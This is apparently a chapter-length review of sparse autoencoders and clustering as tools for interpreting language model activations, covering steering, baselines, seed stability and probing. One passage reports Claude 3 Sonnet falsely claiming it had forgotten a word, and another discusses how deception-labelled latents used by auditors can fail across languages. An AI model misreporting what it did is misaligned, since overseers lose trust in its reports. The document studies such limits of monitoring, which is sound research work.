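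Templeton and colleagues did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet and called it clamping. When they clamped the bridge latent to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping the code error latent to a high value made the model invent an error message for correct code. At a strongly negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug, and with a slightly different prompt it rewrote the code correctly. When they clamped a latent for addition high and asked for the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

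The researchers point out that these results are a fair test of the descriptions, because they wrote each description from texts on which the latent was active, then intervened on texts where it was not. But many of the values they set were five or ten times larger than any seen in normal operation. Interventions that large show what the model does when forced far along a direction, and are weaker evidence of how it uses that direction at ordinary strength.

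Removing a latent that is already active avoids this difficulty. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it completes with "Sacramento". To see which latents mattered, they first estimated each latent's effect:

$$\text{attribution}_i = z_i\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\right)$$

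Here $z_i$ is the latent's activity, $d_i$ is its direction, and $\ell$ is the score the model gives each answer before converting scores to probabilities. The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how Sacramento's lead over Albany responds to small changes in the activation. They then set the active latents to zero one at a time and measured the actual change in that lead. In their case studies, the measured changes had a correlation of 0.8 with the estimates.

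The five latents with the largest effect represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. This looks like a chain of reasoning from player to team to state to capital. When the researchers asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the latents for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. So the latents were not just responding to the topic. No one would have found them by looking for the most active latents, since the Lakers latent ranked only 70th by activity.

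The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On other prompts, the important latents reflected only the wording of the input or the upcoming output, perhaps because the intermediate steps happened in other layers. The example is still better evidence for transfer of mechanism than the steering tests, because it uses values the model computed itself. It shows that some latents at one layer carry intermediate results for some prompts.

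### What improves as dictionaries grow

Larger dictionaries contain more specific latents. For the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary had two counterparts in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also cover subjects that smaller ones leave out. For example, a group of earthquake latents appeared only in dictionaries with at least 4 million latents.

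To find out whether larger also means better, Gao and colleagues tested dictionaries of many sizes, mostly on GPT-2 small, in four ways.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" first put the reconstructed activations back into the model and found that its predictions suffered less with larger dictionaries. A second test searched for the single latent that best separated the two classes in each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or the language of a text. The best latent was generally better in a larger dictionary, though having more latents to choose from would help somewhat by itself. A third test tried to describe each latent by a simple token pattern, which also worked best when the dictionary had many latents and few were active at once.

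The remaining test asked how many output tokens a latent affects. If the model's computation is sparse, removing one real feature should change the scores of only a few tokens. For a vector $v$ of changes in score, the researchers calculated

$$\left(\frac{\|v\|_1}{\|v\|_2}\right)^2$$

If $m$ entries change by the same amount and the others stay fixed, the formula gives exactly $m$, so it measures the effective number of affected tokens. By this measure, removing a latent affected 10–14% of the possible total, while removing one coordinate of the residual stream affected about 60%, nearly the same as for a random vector of changes. The latents' effects also became more concentrated as dictionaries grew.

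The number of active latents had a less consistent effect. With more of them, token patterns described the latents less well, but performance on the classification tasks improved and the effects on the output became sparser. These benefits disappeared at 512 active latents, close to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, where latents are active on a large share of tokens. A larger dictionary improved the results of all four tests, but the best sparsity differed between them. If there were one correct sparsity, it might have been expected to do best on all four.

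How well the largest dictionaries perform depends on the measure. Bricken and colleagues compared the model's loss when using the dictionary's reconstructions with its loss when the MLP's activations were set to zero. By this measure, their dictionary of 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, and one of 131,072 preserved 94.5%. The GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2% on the corresponding measure, but Gao and colleagues consider that figure misleading because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They prefer to measure how much training compute would produce a model that predicts equally well. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The reconstructions were therefore useful, but they lacked much of what distinguishes GPT-4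 from a weaker model.

Templeton and colleagues found more concrete gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-latent dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how rare it was. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance was roughly even for a concept that appeared once in N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, N is about 12 million. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents for the same chance. A reconstruction can still preserve information about a concept that lacks its own latent by combining broader ones, for example one for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York state.

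The team thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and expected that finding them all with current methods would take more compute than training the model. So the third premise holds as a trend, but there is no sign that any dictionary is close to complete.

### Open dictionaries and their users

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are proprietary, which limits what outsiders can check. Several groups have since released dictionaries for open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announced sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its autoencoders use the JumpReLU function, which sets a latent to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above. This avoids the shrinkage described earlier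 without fixing the number of active latents on each token.

The suite also includes transcoders. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its latents describe a step of computation instead of a state. Transcoders also exist for other open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses Qwen 3 transcoders with 163,840 latents each to trace how latents in different layers influence one another. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study how further training changes a model.

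Researchers elsewhere can load and use these dictionaries, which is good evidence that the method runs reliably on modern models but not independent evidence that the latents are the right parts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which draws on several of the open suites, is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". If that claim is correct, the earlier finding that latents do not coincide with neurons may not extend to transcoders.

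*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to test whether latents follow meaning or wording, on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the script can change while everything else stays the same. For each pair of texts, Karne measured overlap as the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one.

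An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39 across the layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. With about 15 latents active on each text, that means roughly eight in common instead of three or four. The pattern also held in two smaller Gemma models and in a Llama model with different autoencoders, so the multilingual bridge latent in Claude was not an isolated case. However, the overlap may reflect the model more than the dictionary. If the model gives similar activations to sentences with the same meaning, most encoders would give them similar latents.

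The result for labels was worse. There are millions of latents, too many for people to read, so a language model labels each one, and websites such as Neuronpedia publish the labels. Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content. These latents were inactive on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase, and up to 1.35 times as often on Cyrillic Serbian as on Latin Serbian. He cautions that selecting latents by their response to English and Russian exaggerates the gap between languages. That selection cannot explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts.

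This matters for auditing models, which is one of the main reasons to build dictionaries. Karne writes that auditors already rely on the labels on latents, and Neuronpedia's demonstration of Gemma Scope 2 is devoted to latents relevant to safety. An auditor who searches for a latent labelled "deception" may find one that works well in English but fails in a language the model has seen less often, and the auditor couldn't tell this from the label.

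Templeton and colleagues tried a small audit. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflict was active. Clamping that latent to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and say that it could not forget. The researchers were not looking for internal conflict, so they found a lead through the dictionary that a search for a known concept would have missed. They wrote that they had shown many latents to be plausibly useful for safety, but had not shown that any actually were.

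### From useful latents to real features

The premises are well supported for selected latents but less so for whole dictionaries. Critics object that even full support would not establish the conclusion, as the four-latent dictionary for the pentagon shows. If one of the five arrows points straight up, the latent that points right matches none of the features. Pushing the activation to the right would still raise the readings of the two features on that side every time, and an experimenter could describe and predict this effect. A latent can therefore have a reliable effect without being one of the model's own features. Showing that latents are real features requires evidence that would be different if the dictionary were merely convenient.

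Agreement between separate models may be the best evidence. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random seed and gave it its own dictionary. The Arabic latent had a close counterpart there, with a correlation of 0.91 between their activities. Across all latents, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The team, otherwise neutral on whether features are real, took this as a sign that they exist beyond individual models. Dictionaries that divided the activations arbitrarily would not be expected to agree this closely. But both transformers learned from the same text, so the shared structure could come from the text. To check this, the team trained a dictionary on a model with shuffled weights and got much poorer latents, though critics have since placed more emphasis on such random baselines.

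Feature splitting makes the conclusion harder to state. If one latent for San Francisco becomes eleven in a larger dictionary, it is unclear which dictionary has the real features. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the true features lie in tight clusters of similar directions, so a small dictionary would have one latent for each cluster and a larger one would separate its members. If so, the smaller dictionary summarizes the larger one, and finding the correct number of features matters less than it first seems. The conjecture is too simple in one respect, because the team also saw latents merge as dictionaries grew.

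The defenders' best reply is that the method can be useful without a single true dictionary. For example, one of the three base64 latents was active mainly on letters and another on digits. The third followed no obvious rule at first, but turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Nobody had suspected that so small a model made this distinction. Anyone can check the finding on new strings, so it doesn't depend on whether the right number of latents was 4,096 or 4 million.

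This reply works for discoveries where the dictionary suggests a hypothesis and a separate test confirms it, but not when the user needs to know that something is absent. An auditor who concludes that a model is not deceiving anyone because no deception latent is active must assume that the dictionary contains such a latent and that it is active in every relevant case. The missing boroughs and the Serbian sentences are evidence against both assumptions.

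Usefulness also has to be measured against simpler methods. For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues took the same handful of examples that had led them to the latent and computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. None of the resulting directions was interpretable from the texts that activated it most, and most failed to steer the model as expected, even where the latent succeeded. This favours the dictionary when examples are scarce, but the researchers claimed no more than that and left open whether the advantage would matter in practice.

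## The case that success on language models proves little

Readable latents, successful edits and good reconstructions are evidence for sparse autoencoders only if a dictionary without the model's features would do worse. Critics have tested this by freezing some of the autoencoder's weights at random values, or by training it on the activations of untrained networks. If an autoencoder that cannot have learned the model's features scores as well as an ordinary one, the ordinary one's score is no evidence that it has learned them.

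The argument concerns a ratio of probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{dictionary contains the model's features})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{dictionary does not})}$$

A score is evidence for the features to the extent that it is more likely when the features are present than when they are absent. Most of the results in favour of transfer bear on how likely the score is when the features are present. Estimating how likely it is when they are absent takes a separate experiment, in which the researcher has good reason to think the features are missing.

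### Good reconstruction without the features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and colleagues, starts with toy data, where missing features can be counted. The team drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, compared with two in the 2022 experiment. They chose this ratio because dictionaries for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They built each activation from an average of 20 features, with strengths around 1.

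Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1, so 20 present features add interference of about 0.45 to any reading. A present feature gives a reading of about 1, plus or minus that interference, but about 40 of the nearly 3,200 absent features will also give readings above 1 by chance.

The team gave every autoencoder the correct dictionary size and L0. They compared TopK and JumpReLU with two newer designs. BatchTopK applies the TopK rule across a whole batch of activations, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Matryoshka autoencoders contain nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones must also reconstruct the activations on their own.

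When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost nothing, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success means that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs failed because of how they train. The team argues that TopK succeeded because a strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

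In the other version of the data, feature frequencies had a long tail, ranging from about 6% of activations down to about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The dictionaries cover more of the data than those percentages suggest. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An autoencoder can therefore do well on average while missing most of the features. Rare features matter more to an auditor, and Templeton and colleagues found gaps among them in the Claude dictionaries.

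One objection is that nobody knows whether real activations are this crowded, since the 32 latents per dimension in a typical dictionary are the experimenter's choice, not a count of the model's features. The toy features are also independent of one another, though Korznikov and colleagues expect that correlations would only make recovery harder. They repeated the test on the correlated data of *SynthSAEBench*, where TopK again came first, with an MMCS of 0.64 to 0.83 depending on $k$. The other three designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50, yet every autoencoder explained at least 77% of the variance. The ranking of designs depends on the data and differs across toy benchmarks, but the lesson about reconstruction is less sensitive to such details. Even on data that satisfy the method's assumptions, an autoencoder can reconstruct well without recovering the features, so good reconstruction of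 language model activations is weak evidence that the method recovers features there.

### Frozen autoencoders on a real model

On a language model there are no known features to count. The team therefore trained ordinary autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. The encoder can still learn when to use each one.
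- A frozen encoder fixes at random what each latent responds to. Training sets only the thresholds and the decoder directions.
- A soft-frozen decoder can turn its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Each autoencoder had 73,728 latents. The interpretability score measured how well an automatically written description of a latent predicted which of 100 new passages activated it. The probing test, similar to Gao and colleagues', measured how accurately the best single latent separated two classes of text. The causal editing test involved copying latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language Parisians speak as French.

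The headline result is that the baselines nearly match full training. The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for a trained autoencoder, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures do not all come from the same baseline, as the full results for BatchTopK show:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
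| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Using the best baseline for each test is a fair way to check whether a baseline can score well on that test. It is a less fair way to judge the autoencoder overall, because no single baseline matches it on every test. The trained autoencoders also usually did better than the baselines. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

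Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so the frozen decoder keeps about 87% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing at layer 12 and about 75% at layer 19. On the editing test, a broken dictionary can score almost as high as a working one. At one Llama layer, a frozen autoencoder that explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing still scored 0.485 on editing, while the trained version scored 0.527.

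### How much the soft-frozen baseline can learn

The interpretability and editing headlines both come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is not really random. Shi and colleagues describe its directions as barely moving from their starting points, but a cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. A direction at that limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to it. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, almost every feature direction is nearly perpendicular to $r$. Training can therefore give a latent a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

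Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out close alignment, but not a cosine of 0.6 between a latent and a feature. They also tried tighter limits, including 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31. At that limit, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score only to 0.68.

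The claim that random dictionaries match trained ones holds up best for probing, where the frozen decoder's directions really were random. It is weak for editing, because the two fully frozen baselines did clearly worse, and for interpretability, because only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. The results do support the more modest claim that none of the three tests can establish that a dictionary has the right directions. Even on the most generous reading, nearly every soft-frozen latent points at least 53 degrees away from the feature it represents, and this barely affects the scores.

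Frozen versions of TopK were also competitive on Gemma, and the team concludes that TopK's success on toy data was an artefact of the simplified setting. That conclusion is too strong, because if the tests can't detect feature recovery, similar scores don't show that TopK failed to recover features on Gemma. The team presents the work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and recommends running the frozen baselines alongside any new design.

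### Autoencoders trained on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (first released as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*), randomized the language model rather than the autoencoder. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. In another they used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but fed in fresh random noise for every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

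Researchers trained TopK autoencoders on trained Pythia models, random versions of them and a noise control, then had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score each description, a model judged whether it fitted the tokens marked in a text. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the noise control scored near chance. The autoencoders also often explained a similar share of the variance in the random and trained networks.

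A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still gives the same word similar activations each time, and any particular word is absent from most of a text. An autoencoder can therefore find latents for individual words, which are easy to describe. This may explain the control result. Heap and colleagues consider whether random networks preserve sparse structure already in the input or add some of their own. Their results on toy networks make both plausible but do not show which happens in Pythia.

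They also found a measure that does separate the cases. Let $\pi(v)$ be the share of a latent's activity that falls on token $v$, among the examples that activate it most. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$$

is zero for a latent that responds to a single token, and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained model, entropy rises from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it tends to stay low.

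This result seems to contradict Bricken and colleagues, who got much poorer latents from a one-layer model with shuffled weights. But Heap and colleagues also found a clear gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models, and it narrowed as the models grew. The comparison with a randomized model that supported the early work therefore doesn't carry over to larger models, where people most want to use the method.

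The criticism applies to average interpretability scores, and so to any claim that a whole dictionary must contain learned features because most of its latents are readable. It is weaker against individual latents that researchers have studied closely. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages, so it detects more than a particular token.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

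Another test keeps the model and method unchanged and trains the autoencoder twice. If the autoencoder finds the model's own features, its initial weights should not matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed.

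Latents were paired one to one to maximize average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner by encoder and by decoder direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were shared for dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an average dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

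Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 for accuracy, but its closest match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single dictionary is therefore likely to miss interpretable latents that another run would find. More training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

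This weakens what looked like the best evidence for real features, the agreement between dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained on two separate models. Those dictionaries were fairly small and trained with an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found that both choices tend to increase agreement. They also learned that Google DeepMind had started every autoencoder in Gemma Scope from the same seed, so agreement among those autoencoders is not independent evidence.

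Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, replied by asking which latents change. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in their starting weights. For each latent $i$ in one of them, they calculated how often a similar direction appeared in the other 95:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

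Each term is 1 if autoencoder $k$ has a direction close enough to $d_i$, and 0 otherwise. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing unstable latents did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents were also active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

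The remaining instability may have a geometric cause. The team built toy data in 32 dimensions with 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders found the ordinary features in nearly every run, but a latent for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The problem resembles the one with the four-latent dictionary for the pentagon, since many sets of directions can describe a plane. Every run finds the plane but represents it with a different set of directions.

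The evidence for such shared regions in GPT-2 is less clear. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one dictionary worked almost as well on another, so these latents tend to occupy the same part of the space. But that part's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space's, and two regions that large would overlap considerably anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

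Their results partly answer the frozen baselines. If trained latents kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, two latents from different seeds would typically have a cosine of at most $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ with each other, even if both had moved towards the same feature. A latent that reappears with a cosine of 0.7 or more in nearly every run has almost certainly moved further from its starting point than this. So at least on GPT-2, about half the dictionary depends much more on the data than on its starting values.

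The team also repeated the experiment of Heap and colleagues. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, descriptions of latents could still score highly, but the share of stable latents collapsed. Measuring stability therefore reveals a difference that interpretability scores don't show. But a stable latent isn't necessarily one of the model's features, because a bias in the training method would recur in every run, as shrinkage does. About 80% of the L1 autoencoders' latents in the study were stable, a higher share than for TopK, but the L1 autoencoders explained less of the variance.

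Seed dependence threatens transfer of mechanism most directly when someone treats the dictionary as an inventory of the units of the model's computation. The reply rebuts the charge of arbitrariness for a large part of each dictionary, and perhaps for some of the regions that the unstable latents span. But it gives no reason to treat an individual unstable latent as one of those units.

### Comparison with ordinary probes

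Usefulness on a practical task can also be evidence for a method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests this with probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict a property of a text from the model's activations. If latents correspond to concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should need less training data and be more robust to misleading data than one built on raw activations.

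The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They used Gemma-2-9B with the Gemma Scope autoencoders and confirmed the main results on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task they picked the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this approach with five standard methods applied to raw activations.

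One study simulated a practitioner who picks the method that scores best on separate validation data, then compared test results with and without the sparse autoencoder among the options. Picking by test score would have favoured the set with more methods. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without it. The autoencoder also gave no advantage when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

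It also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent for the phrase "living room" classified English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 (the probability of ranking a positive example above a negative one). Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations (0.5 is chance) because the latent did not activate on the French phrase. Karne later found the same kind of gap between languages.

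Some apparent successes disappeared against better baselines. One latent revealed that a standard grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, but ordinary logistic regression revealed this too. An earlier positive result from Anthropic had pooled each latent over the whole text by taking its highest value. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the autoencoder's share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline a suitable way to use the whole text:

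$$\sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $q$ and $v$ are learned vectors. The weight on each token depends on $q$, and the information read from it depends on $v$. The share of wins fell to 8.7% against this baseline.

Other researchers have reported better results for sparse autoencoders, especially on safety-related tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the two sets of findings need not conflict. The studies differ in how they combine tokens, choose latents and build baselines, though no single difference explains the whole disagreement. Newer methods have made only a small difference. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports clear gains on SAEBench but marginal ones on the 113 datasets. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), classifiers on latents and on raw activations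 both scored 92.21. A slower method, which searches for the best sparse description of each activation separately, scored 92.38, which suggests that part of the autoencoder's weakness comes from its fast one-step encoder.

Losing to a probe doesn't prove that an autoencoder's latents are wrong, because only the probe is trained on labels. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage, and they call for tests on models with known features. *SynthSAEBench* provides something close to such a test with toy data. Its probes detected features with an average F1 score of 0.974 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. The labels were the true features, so a perfect dictionary would have had no such gap. Some of the shortfall on language models may therefore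 come from the autoencoders rather than the choice of tasks.

Steering has produced a similar dispute. *AxBench* compared ways of making Gemma models talk about a chosen topic, and found that careful prompting worked best, with fine-tuning close behind. Sparse autoencoders lagged, and they also did worse than simple statistical methods at detecting topics. Their defenders reply that the benchmark used them badly. With supervision to select and label the latents, sparse autoencoders steered nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. This suggests that poor labels rather than poor directions caused much of the failure. But the supervised procedure needs labelled examples, and avoiding that need is one of the method's main attractions.

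### Which kinds of transfer are in doubt

None of these experiments is strong evidence against transfer of fit. Trained autoencoders reconstructed activations better than the frozen ones in every comparison, and the critics accept that they reconstruct well. The probing results cast doubt on the method's practical value when a user has labels and a good baseline, but practical value is separate from all three senses of transfer.

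Toy models seem better at predicting how sparse autoencoders will fail on language models than at guaranteeing that they will succeed. The gap between autoencoders and supervised probes appears on both toy data and language models. Rare features are hard to find in both, and the plane in the toy data reproduces some of the instability seen in GPT-2.

The claim that mechanism transfers loses the most support, because interpretability scores, single-latent probing and standard editing tests are all poor evidence for it. The editing test in *Sanity Checks* is especially easy to pass, since it trains a selector to choose which of many latents to copy, and a suitable combination can make up for poor individual directions. Templeton and colleagues' Sacramento experiment was stricter because it tested latents one at a time. Korznikov and colleagues did not run a test of that kind on their frozen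 baselines, so the best evidence for mechanism still lacks that control.

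## The case for clusters and regions instead of sparse sums

Defenders and critics of sparse autoencoders mostly agree that an activation is a sum of features, but they disagree about whether training finds the right ones. Other researchers doubt that an activation is such a sum. They think it is better described by its location in activation space, and that the parts worth finding are groups of nearby activations.

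### One label or several features

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of several features, whereas clustering gives it a single label. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) states that clustering assumes the clusters do not overlap, together they cover the whole space, and the model's behaviour at a cluster's centroid represents its behaviour everywhere in the cluster.

The 2022 toy data, with 512 features and about five present at a time, show what a single label costs. The number of possible sets of five is

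$$\binom{512}{5} = \frac{512 \cdot 511 \cdot 510 \cdot 509 \cdot 508}{5!} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{11}$$

A dictionary of 512 directions can describe all of these sets. Clustering would need 290 billion centroids to give each set its own label, and the labels still wouldn't record how strong each feature is.

With fewer clusters, the labels have to be coarser. A natural choice is to group activations by their strongest features. Suppose exactly five features are present, each with a random strength between 0 and 1, and ignore the overlap between directions. The strongest of the five has an average strength of 5/6, so a centroid for it captures about $(5/6)^2 \approx 0.69$ of a total variance of about 1.65. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

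| Activations grouped by | Clusters needed | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest feature | 512 | 42% |
| Two strongest features | 130,816 | 67% |
| Three strongest features | 22 million | 80% |

Adding one more feature to the label multiplies the number of clusters by more than a hundred.

### Why the count may not apply to language models

This calculation treats the features as independent, so any five can occur together. Proponents of clustering can reply that features may not combine in every possible way in real activations. A clustering needs centroids only for the combinations that occur, and many never do. For example, no token is both in Arabic script and a Python keyword.

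Excluding some combinations is not enough, though. Suppose the 512 features fall into five groups of about 102, such as topics, languages and grammatical roles, and every activation has exactly one feature from each group. This rules out most of the original combinations, but about 11 billion remain. A few thousand clusters would be enough only if the features depended so closely on one another that knowing one largely determined the rest. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that activations spread over many directions across a whole layer but vary along only a few within a small neighbourhood, which suggests this kind of dependence.

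Rumbelow (2026) argues more modestly in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many uses of a dictionary don't require decomposing activations. Labeling an activation by its dominant feature may be enough to detect a concept or see what fine-tuning changed. This argument makes no claim about how the model combines features.

### K-means on language model activations

K-means is roughly a TopK autoencoder that allows one active latent per token and records only which latent is active. If k-means reconstructed activations as well as an autoencoder with many active latents, the autoencoder's success might come from clusters in the data rather than sparse features.

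One researcher tried k-means on Pythia-70M in a weekend experiment. With the same dictionary sizes as the autoencoders, about 4,000 and 16,000, k-means explained 72–87% of the variance in two layers. The better autoencoders often explained more than 90%. In the first version of the results, k-means reached 90%, and only autoencoders with more than 100 active latents matched it. Readers then found that the researcher had calculated explained variance differently from the benchmark. After correcting this, the researcher considered the result evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders. One of the readers found a similar gap on GPT-2, where 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance and an autoencoder with 32 active latents explained 95%.

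The corrected figures are still well above the 42% to 67% that 16,000 clusters would explain for independent features, according to the table. So Pythia's activations differ from that toy data in a way that suits clustering. Features could rarely combine freely, but a few features much stronger than the rest would have the same effect. A control on random Gaussian data would help to interpret the numbers, but the researcher posted only a tentative result and told readers not to trust it. The findings also may not carry over to larger models. One commenter suspected that activations in small models mostly reflect the current token, which suits a single label, while those in larger models belong to several groups at once.

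A 2026 experiment tested whether the clusters are readable in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its author collected nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 and ran k-means on a random million of them, after subtracting the mean and scaling each activation to length one. K-means first made 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two five times, giving a tree with 2,048 leaves. Many clusters had a clear theme. A cluster of nouns divided into objects, spaces, concepts and groups, and separate leaves held the word "in" after a verb, at the start of a sentence and in medical text. Some splits were less tidy, such as one that divided a cluster of verbs but left "is", "was" and "are" on both sides.

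To measure readability, the author gave a language model two sets of 20 snippets, one from a single cluster and one from 20 different clusters, and asked it which was which. It was right about 97% of the time for clusters and 79% for sparse autoencoder latents.

The author cautions that the judge saw more selective examples for the clusters than for the autoencoder. Each set held the 20 best examples. The 64 large clusters had about 161,000 candidates each, so the judge saw only the top 0.01%. The autoencoder's 65,536 latents had about 39 candidates each, so the judge saw about half of the candidates, including weak activations that are often hard to interpret. Even the 2,048 leaves had about 5,000 candidates each.

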